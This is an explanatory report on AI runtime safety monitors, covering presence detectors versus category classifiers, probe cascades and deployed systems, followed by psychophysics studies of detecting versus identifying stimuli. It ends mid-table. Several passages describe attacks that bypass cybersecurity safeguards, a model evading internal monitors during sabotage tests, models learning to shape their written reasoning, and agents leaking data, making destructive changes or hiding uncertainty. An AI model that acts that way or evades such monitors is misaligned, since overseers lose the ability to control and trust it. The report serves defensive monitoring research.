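# Should a safety monitor detect trouble and name its type separately?

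## What does it mean to separate detection from classification?

A runtime monitor scores an AI model's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity while people are using the model. Companies monitor chatbots, and agents that send email or execute code, because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough by itself. When a score looks bad, the monitor raises a flag, and the operator's software or staff respond. An unsafe state is anything the operator wants to catch, such as the model helping someone build a weapon or acting outside its permissions.

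An operator might want to know whether anything is wrong in a suspicious exchange and, if so, what kind of problem it is. A presence detector is the part of a monitor that checks only for the first, and a category classifier is the part that identifies the second. Engineers can build them as separate components or have one component do both jobs. The choice affects which failures the monitor misses, how many harmless exchanges set off an alarm, and what people can do with an alarm.

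Monitors of this kind are older than chatbots. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues surveyed those used in the vision systems of self-driving cars, drones and surgical robots. They define a safety monitor as a component that checks whether specific safety properties still hold and triggers a corrective action if they don't. They complain that most research covers the checking and neglects the action.

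### What a monitor reads, and what comes out

Some monitors read text, using a second language model to check what the user wrote and what the first model wrote back. The first model's text often includes reasoning written before the visible answer and, for agents, tool calls, which are instructions to run a program or fetch a file. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of monitoring models whose training and test data both included models' written reasoning. Text monitors can be precise, but frequent calls to a second model take time and money.

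The option that needs less computation is an activation probe. As a language model processes each token (a word or a piece of one), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that turns those numbers into a score. The simplest version multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the monitored model has already computed the activations, so the only added computation is the probe itself. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters. It gives a new harm score at every token, so an alarm can go off partway through a request or a reply.

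A monitor may output a single number or much more. The monitor in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) gives a safety label on a five-level scale, a continuous risk score, and a harm category from a list of 15 plus "none".

The operator decides what happens after a flag. *PGuard* (2026), a probe-based monitor from Alibaba, lets an application report the flagged content, interrupt the reply or steer it toward safer content. The available options depend on the probe's timing. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) describes software that can run a probe inline, where it can abort the request before the next token, or alongside the model, where it adds no delay but can only observe.

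### Three designs

The operator of a company assistant with access to email and customer files might worry that it will help someone with weapons, leak data, or exceed its permissions.

The first design is a single classifier that divides a probability of 1 among four labels (safe, weapons, leak and permissions) and picks the label with the highest probability. Suppose it gives an odd exchange 0.40 for safe, 0.25 for weapons, 0.20 for leak and 0.15 for permissions. It picks "safe", even though it has put 60% of its probability on something being wrong. The operator could fix this by adding up the three unsafe probabilities and flagging exchanges based on the total, which would use the single classifier as a kind of presence detector.

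*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) comes close to the single-classifier design, which doesn't separate detection from classification. The first token it generates names one category, and the text counts as unsafe only if that category's own probability reaches a cut-off, which its developers set at 0.8 for model responses in their experiments. A response could get 0.60 for "malicious code" and 0.35 for "hacker attack", two neighbouring categories on its list. It would pass as safe because neither category reaches 0.8, even though together they total 0.95. The developers don't discuss this case, but it follows from the rule they published. In practice, a model trained to commit to one label may rarely split its probability like that.

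The second design is a classifier bank, which has separate detectors for weapons, leaks and permissions, and flags an exchange if any of them fires. The scores needn't add up to 1, so an assistant that emails customer records to an outsider without authorization can set off two detectors at once. PGuard's flagging rule works this way, with a separate cut-off for each category. A bank can miss trouble when no single score reaches its cut-off, such as when each detector needs 0.5 to fire and an exchange scores 0.4 on all three. Each detector added to the bank also brings its own false alarms.

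The third design first runs a presence detector, trained to distinguish safe exchanges from unsafe ones of every kind, and then runs a category classifier on whatever the detector flags. Qwen3Guard works roughly like this. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes it as sorting prompts into safe, controversial or unsafe, after which it may attach a harm category to the controversial and unsafe ones. The odd exchange from the first example could now be flagged without a convincing label. The detector could also miss it, because a detector whose unsafe training examples covered only weapons, leaks and permission breaches may have learned to recognize only those.

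### Two questions, or one question asked twice

Many two-stage monitors are cascades, which don't separate detection from classification. The first stage uses little compute to screen everything and passes suspicious cases to a second stage that uses more. Both stages give a yes-or-no verdict on whether there is trouble, and the second is more accurate.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a cascade of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic built it to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage costs about a third as much to run as the second and sends roughly 10% of traffic onward. Its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal, so it can flag harmless exchanges fairly often. Kramár and colleagues use two cut-offs on a probe's score. An exchange passes if it scores below the lower one and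 counts as an attack if it scores above the upper one, and a language model decides the cases in between. The probe and language model together made fewer errors than either alone, with about 8% of cases going to the language model, though the error bars are wide.

Neither system needs categories. Both divide the work between a cheaper stage and a more expensive one, whereas a presence detector and the category classifier that follows it do different tasks. The two designs are easy to confuse because both are drawn as two boxes joined by an arrow marked "flagged". The good results from cascades are evidence about saving money and correcting the first stage's mistakes, but not about whether a monitor misses trouble it can't classify.

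A system can detect trouble in one stage and classify it in another. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposes a cascade that starts with a probe for one broad property, whether an error in the conversation could seriously harm the user. The probe takes little compute, and a later stage that uses more could then identify the specific type of trouble.

### Scores, cut-offs and errors

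Whichever design the operator picks, each part that raises a flag has to turn a score into a yes or a no. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists have used since the 1950s, is the standard tool for analysing such decisions. It assumes that unsafe cases score higher than safe ones on average, but that the two groups' scores overlap. The operator chooses an alarm cut-off, and the monitor flags everything above it. The hit rate is the share of unsafe cases that get flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that get flagged.

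Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives an example in which an observer says "yes" on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and 21 of 60 trials without one. For a safety monitor, the trials with a signal correspond to unsafe exchanges and those without to safe ones. The monitor's hit rate would be 47/60, or 78%, and its false-alarm rate would be 21/60, or 35%.

To find out how well the scores separate the two groups, assume that both follow bell curves of equal width. A false-alarm rate of 35% puts the cut-off 0.385 standard deviations above the average safe score. A hit rate of 78% puts it 0.784 standard deviations below the average unsafe score. The distance between the averages is the sum, about 1.17. This is d′ ("d-prime"):

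d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.784 − (−0.385) ≈ 1.17

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve.

If only the cut-off changes and the detector stays the same, d′ remains 1.17, and the same formula gives the other rows of this table.

| Cut-off, in standard deviations above the average safe score | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 88% |
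| 0.385 (Landy's example) | 35% | 78% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 32% |
| 2.326 | 1% | 12% |

The ROC curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. A better detector has a higher curve, while changing the cut-off only moves the operator along the same curve. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one, which is about 80% here. Even so, the bottom of the table shows that an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of safe exchanges would catch one unsafe exchange in eight. The right cut-off depends on how rare unsafe cases are and how bad each kind of mistake is.

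This is also why a hit rate means little by itself. Alfano and colleagues report that their probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments and a text monitor caught 72.7%. The comparison is informative because they calibrated to flag no more than 5% of benign validation conversations. Such calibration may not hold on other data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a cut-off set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding but benign prompts in an independent set.

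### A cut-off is not a threshold

Engineers usually call the alarm cut-off a threshold, but psychologists use that word for something else. The difference matters here because much of the evidence on detecting something without identifying it comes from psychology.

Landy describes an experiment in which an observer looks for a face in a noisy image. The face appears at one of six contrast levels, or not at all, in random order. Because the observer can't know which level is coming, they have to use a single cut-off throughout, while d′ grows as the face gets clearer. The detection threshold is the contrast at which the observer reaches some set accuracy, for instance d′ = 1. It is a physical amount of signal, and it depends on the observer's eyesight. If the observer becomes more willing to say "yes", hits and false alarms both go up, but d′ and the threshold stay the same. An operator can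 change an alarm cut-off by editing one number, but needs a better detector to lower the detection threshold.

The identification threshold is the signal strength at which the observer can say what is present, again to a set accuracy. If it is higher than the detection threshold, the observer can notice but not name a range of weak signals. Detection and naming rates alone don't show whether a monitor has the same gap. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of unsafe exchanges and correctly names 50%. Its scores may contain enough information to notice the other 30% but too little to name them, or the operator may have set a lax cut-off for flags and a strict one for labels.

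### Noticing and naming

The case for separating detection from classification begins with the intuition that naming a problem takes more information than noticing one. Knowing that the company assistant is leaking data means knowing that something is wrong, but evidence can rule out "safe" without showing which kind of trouble is present. A monitor that must name a problem before it raises a flag may therefore miss problems it can't name. The worry is greatest for kinds of trouble that nobody put on the list. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a driving system whose training categories did not include dogs. When a dog crosses the road, none of the system's possible answers is correct. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* raises the same concern about language models, where an operator who must choose in advance which concepts to monitor risks blind spots.

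Some test results fit the intuition. In *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety classifiers for Polish, one model could tell safe from unsafe text reasonably well but had a macro F1 of only 36.3% when sorting it into categories, against 66.3% for the best model. Macro F1 balances hits against false alarms and averages over the categories. This is weak support, because the study attributes the low score to a probable mismatch between the model, which can give several labels at once, and the test, which was designed for one.

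One objection to separating the two is that a flag may be useless if it doesn't name the type of trouble. A data leak, a permissions breach and help with weapons call for different responses, probably from different people. Without a type, the person on duty has to read the whole exchange to work out what went wrong. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, use harm categories to route cases under the right policy and to keep audit logs. Even a verdict of "unsafe" can be hard to interpret because, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, organizations with different safety policies understand the word differently. How much the type matters depends on the response. Software can block a reply without knowing the type, and *PL-Guard* treats the yes-or-no decision as the main purpose of a deployed monitor.

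Naming the type of trouble might even help a monitor detect it, which would undercut the first intuition. GLiGuard has a yes-or-no safety classifier alongside its harm categories, and Zaratiana and colleagues compared flagging on the yes-or-no part alone with flagging when either part detected harm. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the categories caught prompts that the yes-or-no part had missed, and F1 rose from 95.8 to 99.0. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which has more borderline material, F1 fell from 73.0 to 69.0 as false alarms increased. Average F1 rose by 0.7 points over five prompt benchmarks and didn't change for model responses. Lowering the cut-off on the yes-or-no part should also produce more hits and more false alarms. Zaratiana and colleagues kept their cut-offs at 0.5, so their comparison doesn't show whether the categories added new information or just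 made the monitor flag more.

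## How do deployed AI monitors divide the work?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all described monitors that work in stages. Anthropic's and Google's later stages repeat the first stage's job with more computation. The two stages of OpenAI's misuse monitor check for different things, although neither is quite a test for whether trouble is present.

### OpenAI's misuse monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a two-tier monitor for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. All three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) run behind it. The first tier is a fast classifier that flags messages concerning either area. Flagged messages go to the second tier, a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It determines which part of OpenAI's list of threats a response falls into, if any, and blocks the response if that part counts as high-risk.

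Suppose a student asks Sol how a certain toxin stops nerves from firing. The first tier may well flag the exchange, because it detects topics such as toxins whether or not the exchange is harmful. The safety reasoner then checks the answer, classifies it as textbook material and lets it through. If another user asks for help improving a method for producing the same toxin, the first tier flags that exchange for the same reason, but the safety reasoner blocks the response because OpenAI restricts that kind of help.

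A topic detector should miss few harmful requests within its subject, since a request for help with a pathogen is nearly always recognizable as biology. But it also flags much of the ordinary work of microbiologists and security engineers. It doesn't cover other subjects, so a request for help with fraud would pass the first tier however harmful it was, and OpenAI has to rely on other safeguards for those subjects.

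This monitor divides the work by how much compute each step takes and by the question each step answers, but in an unusual order. It identifies the subject, then the type, and then decides whether anything is wrong enough to block, because that decision depends on the type.

Whether a request is blocked also depends on who is asking. OpenAI lets vetted security researchers get some help that the monitor blocks for everyone else, but it still blocks the highest-risk categories for them. A monitor that could only output "unsafe" couldn't apply that rule, so a category classifier is useful in practice even if categories don't improve detection.

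On Sol and Terra, the first tier uses both classifiers that read the model's activations and an updated version of the topic classifiers from earlier releases. If any of them flags content, that content goes to the safety reasoner. Luna uses only the updated topic classifiers.

OpenAI tested the two tiers together on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic, cases its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic cases. The table shows the hit rates. The last column was calculated for this report and shows what the overall rate would be if the prompt and response checks missed cases independently.

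| Domain | Prompts | Responses | Overall | Overall, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI doesn't define "overall" beside these figures, but it probably means that at least one of the two checks caught the case. If so, the two cybersecurity checks miss mostly the same cases, and checking the prompt as well as the response raises the hit rate by less than one percentage point. A second check adds little if whatever caused the first to miss a case is still present. This applies to any design with several parts, including one that splits detection from classification.

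An engineer also can't tell from the figures which tier to fix. The 80.6% for cybersecurity could mean that the first tier recognized 98% of the cases and the safety reasoner caught about 82% of those it received, in which case the system needs a better judge of harm. It could also mean that the first tier recognized only 85% and the safety reasoner caught about 95% of those, in which case the system needs a better topic detector. The table doesn't include false-alarm rates either.

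OpenAI argues that a single missed response matters less than it might seem, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange had an independent 19.4% chance of being missed, five in a row would be missed about 0.03% of the time. But the misses aren't independent when one technique works repeatedly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, found such techniques against the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those reported to it, and the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

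### Pausing an answer halfway

Besides detecting topics, the activation classifiers on Sol and Terra scan the model's activations as it writes for patterns that suggest it may be about to produce harmful content. If they find one, the system stops sending text to the user and runs a separate check. It resumes if the check finds nothing harmful and otherwise blocks the rest of the answer. OpenAI applies this arrangement to higher-risk uses. It trains the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

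Both stages here look for harmful content, so they differ only in how much compute they use. The pause makes a false alarm much less serious, because a harmless user waits a little longer for the answer instead of losing it.

OpenAI estimates that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its previous models. It acknowledges that the safeguards also hinder harmless users, who can retry on a less capable model. The tenfold increase could come from a better detector or from a lower alarm cut-off.

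To tell these apart, you need results on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes such results from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, which tested the models with their safeguards switched on. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 99% of the benign ones. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. That looks like a big improvement in safety. But the false-alarm rate went from 1% to 4.7%, and putting both pairs of numbers into the formula for d′ gives:

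- GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.42 − (−2.33) ≈ 2.74
- GPT-6 Astra: 0.95 − (−1.67) ≈ 2.62

If the usual bell-curve assumptions hold, Astra's setup was stricter than Sol's but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Sol's slight advantage could come from rounding the 99%. The test counts both the model's refusals and the monitor's blocks, so it doesn't measure the monitor alone, but it does show how easily a change of cut-off can be mistaken for a better detector.

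### Watching the model as well as the user

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, kept the two-tier monitor and the activation classifiers. The monitor now takes in more context for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. The main addition was a second monitor for misalignment, which looks for signs that the model is acting outside what the user intended. OpenAI's examples include transferring sensitive data without authorization and making destructive changes that nobody requested.

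The misalignment monitor reads the model's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation. It runs alongside the agent without holding up each step, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. When it detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to continue, so the user is the last stage of the cascade. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the monitor would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work that doesn't seem to involve cybersecurity.

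OpenAI added this monitor, which looks for the model misbehaving on its own, because its misuse monitor was built for another problem. The aim can't have been to save money, since the monitor covers all external use in which Astra calls tools, "with significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Together the two monitors work like a classifier bank with two very broad categories, user misuse and model misbehavior, so an alert from either one gives the operator a rough label.

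The misalignment monitor pauses an agent based on how serious a problem seems, which is separate from whether there is a problem and what type it is. OpenAI reran 50,319 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, and labelled any misaligned behaviour by severity. It found problems at the two lowest levels, such as ignoring an instruction or hiding uncertainty, on 14.8% of tasks. It recorded only 42 flags at level three, or 0.083% of tasks, and none at level four. A monitor that paused the agent whenever anything was wrong would interrupt about one task in seven. These labels come from a simulation, not the deployed monitor, but they suggest that a monitor that only detected whether a problem was present would be close to useless for this job unless it counted only serious problems.

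OpenAI has a longer chain for monitoring the models its own staff use. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Judging by their names, the first two layers detect whether something looks wrong and the later ones determine what happened. If so, this is the closest of OpenAI's systems to detection followed by classification, with classification left until the layers that need less compute have removed most of the traffic.

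All of this depends on monitors having evidence to read. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable than those that also read its reasoning. But written reasoning may be getting less trustworthy. OpenAI measured how often models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating between upper and lower case. For reasoning of about a thousand tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Splitting a text monitor into a detector and a classifier doesn't solve this problem, since both would read the same doctored text. Activation probes at least read the model's internal activations instead of its text.

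Some evidence suggests that it helps to have layers that fail in different ways. OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from training its models to refuse dangerous biology requests, so that the two won't make the same mistakes. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case where the classifiers apparently made up for a gap in the model's own training. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused all of them without the classifiers.

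### The same question at two prices

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a purer example of dividing stages by how much computation they need, because every stage looks for dangerous help with weapons. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the model's activations. Exchanges that look suspicious go to an ensemble, a set of classifiers whose scores the system combines. The ensemble includes a separate model that reads the reply together with the conversation before it, because a reply can look harmless on its own.

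Cunningham and colleagues report that the system needs one-fortieth of the computation of their baseline, a single large classifier that reads every exchange. It refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or one request in 2,000. It would be very hard to reach a refusal rate that low with a probe alone without missing many harmful exchanges.

The probe for cyber misuse built by Alfano and colleagues gives a sense of how much a second stage can help. Its hit rate and target false-alarm rate correspond to a d′ of about 3.1. If a probe of that quality had to refuse requests by itself and could wrongly refuse only 0.05% of harmless ones, it would need a cut-off so high that it caught only about 44% of harmful exchanges. If it could instead send 10% of harmless exchanges to a second stage, roughly the share that Anthropic's cascade escalates, it would pass on about 97% of the harmful ones.

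The probe is equally good in both cases. Its cut-off can be lower in the second because false alarms lead to some extra computation instead of a refusal. The second stage then has to clear 199 of every 200 harmless exchanges it receives to bring the refusal rate back down to 0.05%. This is hard, but the second stage receives only a tenth of the traffic and can use much more computation on each exchange. It can't catch the 3% that the probe let through.

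These estimates are rough because bell curves are least reliable far out in the tails, and because Alfano and colleagues counted hits by segment but set the cut-off by conversation. Still, the gap between 44% and 97% is large enough that better data would probably not eliminate it.

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues designed for Google's Gemini looks for attempts to use the model in cyberattacks. In its January 2026 highlights, *AI Safety at the Frontier* described Anthropic's and Google's work as showing that activation probes had become a practical part of deployed safeguards. It also noted that known attacks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google tried, and that both systems address only misuse, not the possibility that a model might learn to evade its own probes.

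The academic case for putting probes first also rests heavily on how little computation they use. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on realistic ones from other sources. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the job, while using about a millionth of the computation. If a probe screens all traffic and escalates 5% of it to a language model, the two stages together use about 5% of the computation needed for the language model to read everything.

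These probes detect high-stakes conversations, which is a broader category than harmful ones. A conversation about a drug overdose is high-stakes even if the user is a worried parent and the model gives excellent advice. Like OpenAI's topic detector, the probes pick out conversations where trouble would matter and leave another component to find it. In a cascade built this way, the stages would differ in what they detect as well as in how much compute they use. The main comparison between probes and language models doesn't test that arrangement, because both classified conversations by whether they were high-stakes.

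At the opposite extreme, Alfano and colleagues' probe looks only for cyber misuse, so the type of trouble is already known when it flags something. A category classifier placed after it could only add detail.

### One model for both answers

Other monitors give the verdict and the type together. An early example is Meta's Llama Guard, a language model first released in 2023. It receives a conversation and a list of harm categories, then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", it then writes the codes of the categories that apply. Qwen3Guard works similarly.

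The same model reads everything in this design, so screening doesn't save money. The design still separates detecting trouble from naming its type, because Llama Guard generates text one token at a time and has to output "unsafe" before it names any category. The probability it gives to that first word can draw on evidence for every category at once.

YuFeng-XGuard names a category first, so it can miss a harmful response when it splits its probability between two neighbouring categories. A model that gives its verdict first could put 0.95 on "unsafe" and only then split its probability between categories. So an operator can get at least one benefit of a presence detector without adding a second component. Changing the output order and the flagging rule keeps uncertainty about the category from lowering the score used to flag a response.

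Llama Guard doesn't provide a detector for unlisted kinds of trouble. The categories in its prompt define what counts as unsafe, so "safe" may be the right answer under its instructions for a harm that isn't on the list. An operator can add a category to the prompt without retraining the model, but someone has to think of that category first.

When the two jobs share one model, they also affect each other during training. Learning to distinguish weapons from data leaks might make the model better at recognizing danger, or it might use up capacity needed for the verdict. GLiGuard's mixed results don't show which happens, because in that test the categories could add alarms but never remove one.

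OpenAI's safety reasoner puts the category first, like YuFeng-XGuard, but it can write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. In principle, it can then recognize that a response falls between two high-risk categories and still block it. Reasoning at length about every message would take a lot of compute, so the topic detector runs first and passes on only some of them.

### What the savings leave untested

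The best-supported claims about these systems are that Anthropic's cascade cuts computation by a factor of 40 and that the high-stakes probes use a millionth of the computation that language models do. The gains in accuracy are harder to attribute to any one design choice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* changed the classifiers' input, added a cascade and introduced probes. OpenAI added activation classifiers and updated its topic classifiers in the same release, and published hit rates only for the whole system.

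A test of whether separating detection from classification helps would have to compare a monitor that has a separate presence detector with one that doesn't, using the same exchanges, equal computation and equal false-alarm rates. None of the systems here comes with that comparison. The GLiGuard experiment comes closest, but Zaratiana and colleagues didn't match the false-alarm rates.

Nor does it help that three leading companies have arrived at staged designs, since the savings alone would give them good reason to.

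## Can people detect something without knowing what it is?

Psychologists have studied this question for decades, mostly by showing people barely visible patterns. In some experiments, people can detect a pattern that is too faint for them to identify. In others, they can identify a pattern even when it is just strong enough to detect.

In *Discrimination at Threshold*, Watson and Robson (1981) made observers both detect and name a pattern on every trial, to keep differing cut-offs from creating a false gap between the two tasks. Tones marked two short intervals, and one of two patches of faint stripes, called gratings, appeared in one of them. The two gratings were presented in random order across trials. The observer had to say which interval contained a grating and which grating it was, guessing when unsure.

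Nachmias and Weber introduced this two-by-two forced-choice method in 1975. Someone who sees nothing will score about 50% on both questions, and being readier to say "yes" doesn't help because neither is a yes-or-no question. Watson and Robson showed each grating 48 times at each of three or four contrasts, then estimated the detection and identification thresholds, each set at 82% correct.

In one pair, one grating was steady (0 Hz) and the other flickered twice a second (2 Hz). The observer needed roughly 40% more contrast (about 3 decibels) to identify the steady grating than to detect it, and roughly 25% more (about 2 decibels) to identify the flickering one than to detect it. When the pair was 0 Hz and 8 Hz, he identified each grating about as often as he detected it.

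At the lowest contrast, he identified the 8 Hz grating more often than he detected it. Watson and Robson put this down to a habit of answering "8 Hz" when he hadn't seen anything, which would also have lowered his score on the steady grating. They averaged the results for the two gratings to reduce the effect of this habit.

### Labelled detectors

Many theories of vision at the time assumed that people have a collection of detectors, each responding to a different range of patterns, and that people see a pattern when at least one detector responds strongly enough. These theories explain how people detect a pattern but not how they identify it, because the theories reduce all the responses to a single number, which is high whichever pattern is present.

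Watson and Robson proposed that the detectors are labelled, meaning that the observer can tell one detector's response from another's. Suppose some detectors respond to slow flicker and others to fast flicker. An 8 Hz grating sets off only the fast ones and a steady grating only the slow ones, so the observer can identify the grating by which detector fires. A 2 Hz grating sets off many of the same detectors as a steady one, so when one of those fires, the observer can't tell which grating it was. Comparing the responses of several detectors might distinguish the two, but Watson and Robson calculated that at least about 60% of detections at threshold involve only one detector.

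By testing many pairs, they could count how many sets of labelled detectors they needed to explain the results. They needed two for flicker rate. For stripe width, they needed seven when the gratings were steady but only three when the gratings flickered at 16 Hz. The same person could therefore distinguish faint patterns finely when they were steady but only coarsely when they flickered fast.

These counts depend on the model. Watson was the observer for most of the data. Three other experienced observers gave similar results, though they also knew the experiment's purpose.

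People may fail to tell two patterns apart even when different detectors respond to them because, as Watson and Robson point out, the detectors may be selective but unlabelled. A classifier bank would have the same limitation if it had separate detectors for weapons and data leaks but reported only that one of them had fired. Engineers could fix that by recording which one fired. This comparison between eyes and software is fairly safe because it relies only on what a label is, not on any similarity between brains and language models.

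### When labels overlap

Detectors can also have labels that aren't very useful. Solomon and Morgan (2020) tested this in *Models for discriminating image blur from loss of contrast*, using images of small chessboards. On each trial, the observer saw two chessboards, one after the other. In one, every other column was either blurrier or lower in contrast than the rest. The observer chose the altered chessboard and then said whether the change was in blur or contrast. Some chessboards were normal, and others were scrambled to remove their sharp edges while keeping the same mix of coarse and fine detail.

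Four observers each did about 1,700 trials with each kind of chessboard. That gave 16 combinations of observer, chessboard and type of change. In two of them, accuracy at naming the change didn't improve as the change got bigger, so Solomon and Morgan couldn't measure an identification threshold. The identification threshold was higher than the detection threshold in 12 of the other 14, and the difference was statistically significant in nine.

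With scrambled chessboards, Morgan, who was one of the observers, correctly called a change in contrast "contrast" no more than about 68% of the time. This was true however large the change was, so faintness can't explain it. Solomon and Morgan's models fit the results better if the blur detector also responded to contrast, if the contrast detector also responded to blur, or if random noise tended to push the two detectors in opposite directions. When detectors overlap, a stronger signal can set off both without helping the observer tell which kind of change it was.

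Solomon and Morgan also applied Watson and Robson's stricter test, which checks whether observers who detect a change always name it correctly on the same trial. None of the four observers passed, even with normal chessboards. Average thresholds can therefore be close together even when observers sometimes detect a change without naming it correctly.

In *Detection and discrimination of texture modulations*, Prins and Kingdom (2003) asked observers which of two textures varied in orientation, stripe width or contrast, and what kind of variation it was. When the variations were barely detectable, observers found those in stripe width and contrast harder to tell apart than to detect.

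A detector that adds up evidence over a wide area can lose all information about which pattern it detected. In *Area summation in human vision at and above detection threshold* (2007), Meese and Summers used a full patch of stripes and a version in which the stripes faded in and out in a checkerboard pattern. They adjusted the two to be equally easy to detect, then tried to tell which was which, and needed much more contrast to do this than to detect them. When the checkerboard version was faint and lay on top of a visible full patch, observers said that the whole patch seemed to change. Meese and Summers concluded that one process had pooled the evidence for both patterns.

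These results suggest how monitors might behave, although the experiments did not test any. Neighbouring categories, such as YuFeng-XGuard's malicious code and hacker attacks, probably share much of the same evidence, so a more blatant request might be no easier to assign to one of them. Weapons and data leaks have less in common, so a monitor that can detect both may have little trouble telling them apart. These predictions assume that the monitor's task has the same structure as the task in the experiments, and they could fail for a particular model.

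### Noticing that something changed

Forced-choice experiments make people guess, so they can answer correctly without feeling that they saw anything. Researchers who study awareness therefore also ask people what they experienced. One common rating scale includes the level "I saw a glimpse of something, but don't know what it was".

Kiefer, Frühauf and Kammer (2023), in *Subjective and objective measures of visual awareness converge*, compared that scale with people's accuracy. They flashed words on a screen and quickly covered them with meaningless shapes. Twenty people said which of two intervals had contained a word or, in another task, which of two words was in capitals. Thresholds based on the ratings followed a similar pattern to those based on accuracy, across both tasks and two levels of contrast. This is some reason to take people seriously when they report glimpsing something they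 can't name.

Detecting changes in a scene is a more lifelike test. In *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Change Detection and Identification*, Hughes, Caplovitz and colleagues (2012) showed nine observers a ring of 18 coloured shapes for half a second. A second ring immediately replaced it, usually with one item changed in colour, shape or both. Observers noticed 93.1% of the changes and reported a change on fewer than 0.4% of the trials without one. When they noticed a change, they pointed to the right place 97.7% of the time but correctly named both the old and new items only 14.6% of the time.

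Most errors concerned the old item, which observers named correctly 18.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the new one. The old item had already vanished by the time the change drew their attention. Observers detected and located the change without fully identifying it, but the main cause wouldn't affect a monitor with a saved transcript, which can reread whatever came before the alarm.

Hughes and colleagues also describe an experiment by Turatto and Bridgeman in which colour cues told people which items were most likely to change. The cues made people much better at identifying changes in shape but had only a small effect on how quickly and accurately people detected those changes. This suggests that identifying a change depends more on attention than detecting it does.

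### Sensing a change, or checking a hunch?

This is harder to show with natural scenes. Rensink (2004) alternated two versions of a picture, with a blank screen between them to hide the flash that would normally reveal the change. People pressed a key when they first detected a change and again when they could see what it was. For 30% of them, the second press reliably came more than a second after the first. Rensink argued that these people could sense a change before they could see it.

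*Detecting Unidentified Changes* (Howe and Webb, 2014) recounts Simons and colleagues' objection that people might press the key on a hunch, then wait for the change to repeat before confirming it. A change took 1.28 seconds to repeat in Rensink's experiment, so anyone who did this would wait slightly more than a second. When Simons and colleagues repeated the experiment and required a gap of 1.5 seconds instead, more than 80% of the people who had seemed to sense changes no longer qualified. Those people also raised more false alarms when nothing had changed. On this account, people use a single process, with a lax cut-off for the first key press and a strict one for the second.

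Howe and Webb removed the opportunity to check. They showed observers a portrait photograph for 1.5 seconds, a blank screen for one second, and a second photograph of the same woman. In 100 trials, one of nine things had changed, such as her glasses, hat or lipstick. In another 40, only her pose was different. Observers said whether there had been a change and, if they said yes, picked it from a list of nine.

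Some people will say "yes" without having noticed anything and then pick the wrong item. We can estimate how often this happens from the trials without a change. Suppose an observer says "yes" on 25% of those trials and misses 30 of the 100 changes. If the observer also guesses "yes" on 25% of the changes they don't notice, the 30 misses are the other 75%, so there were 40 unnoticed changes and the observer guessed "yes" on ten of them. A blind pick from nine items is wrong eight times out of nine, so guessing should produce about nine trials with a correct "yes" and the wrong item. Only trials beyond that number are evidence that the observer noticed something without identifying it.

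Howe and Webb ran four experiments with ten observers in each. The table gives the average results for every 100 changes.

| What observers saw | Changes noticed | Noticed but not identified | Expected from guessing |
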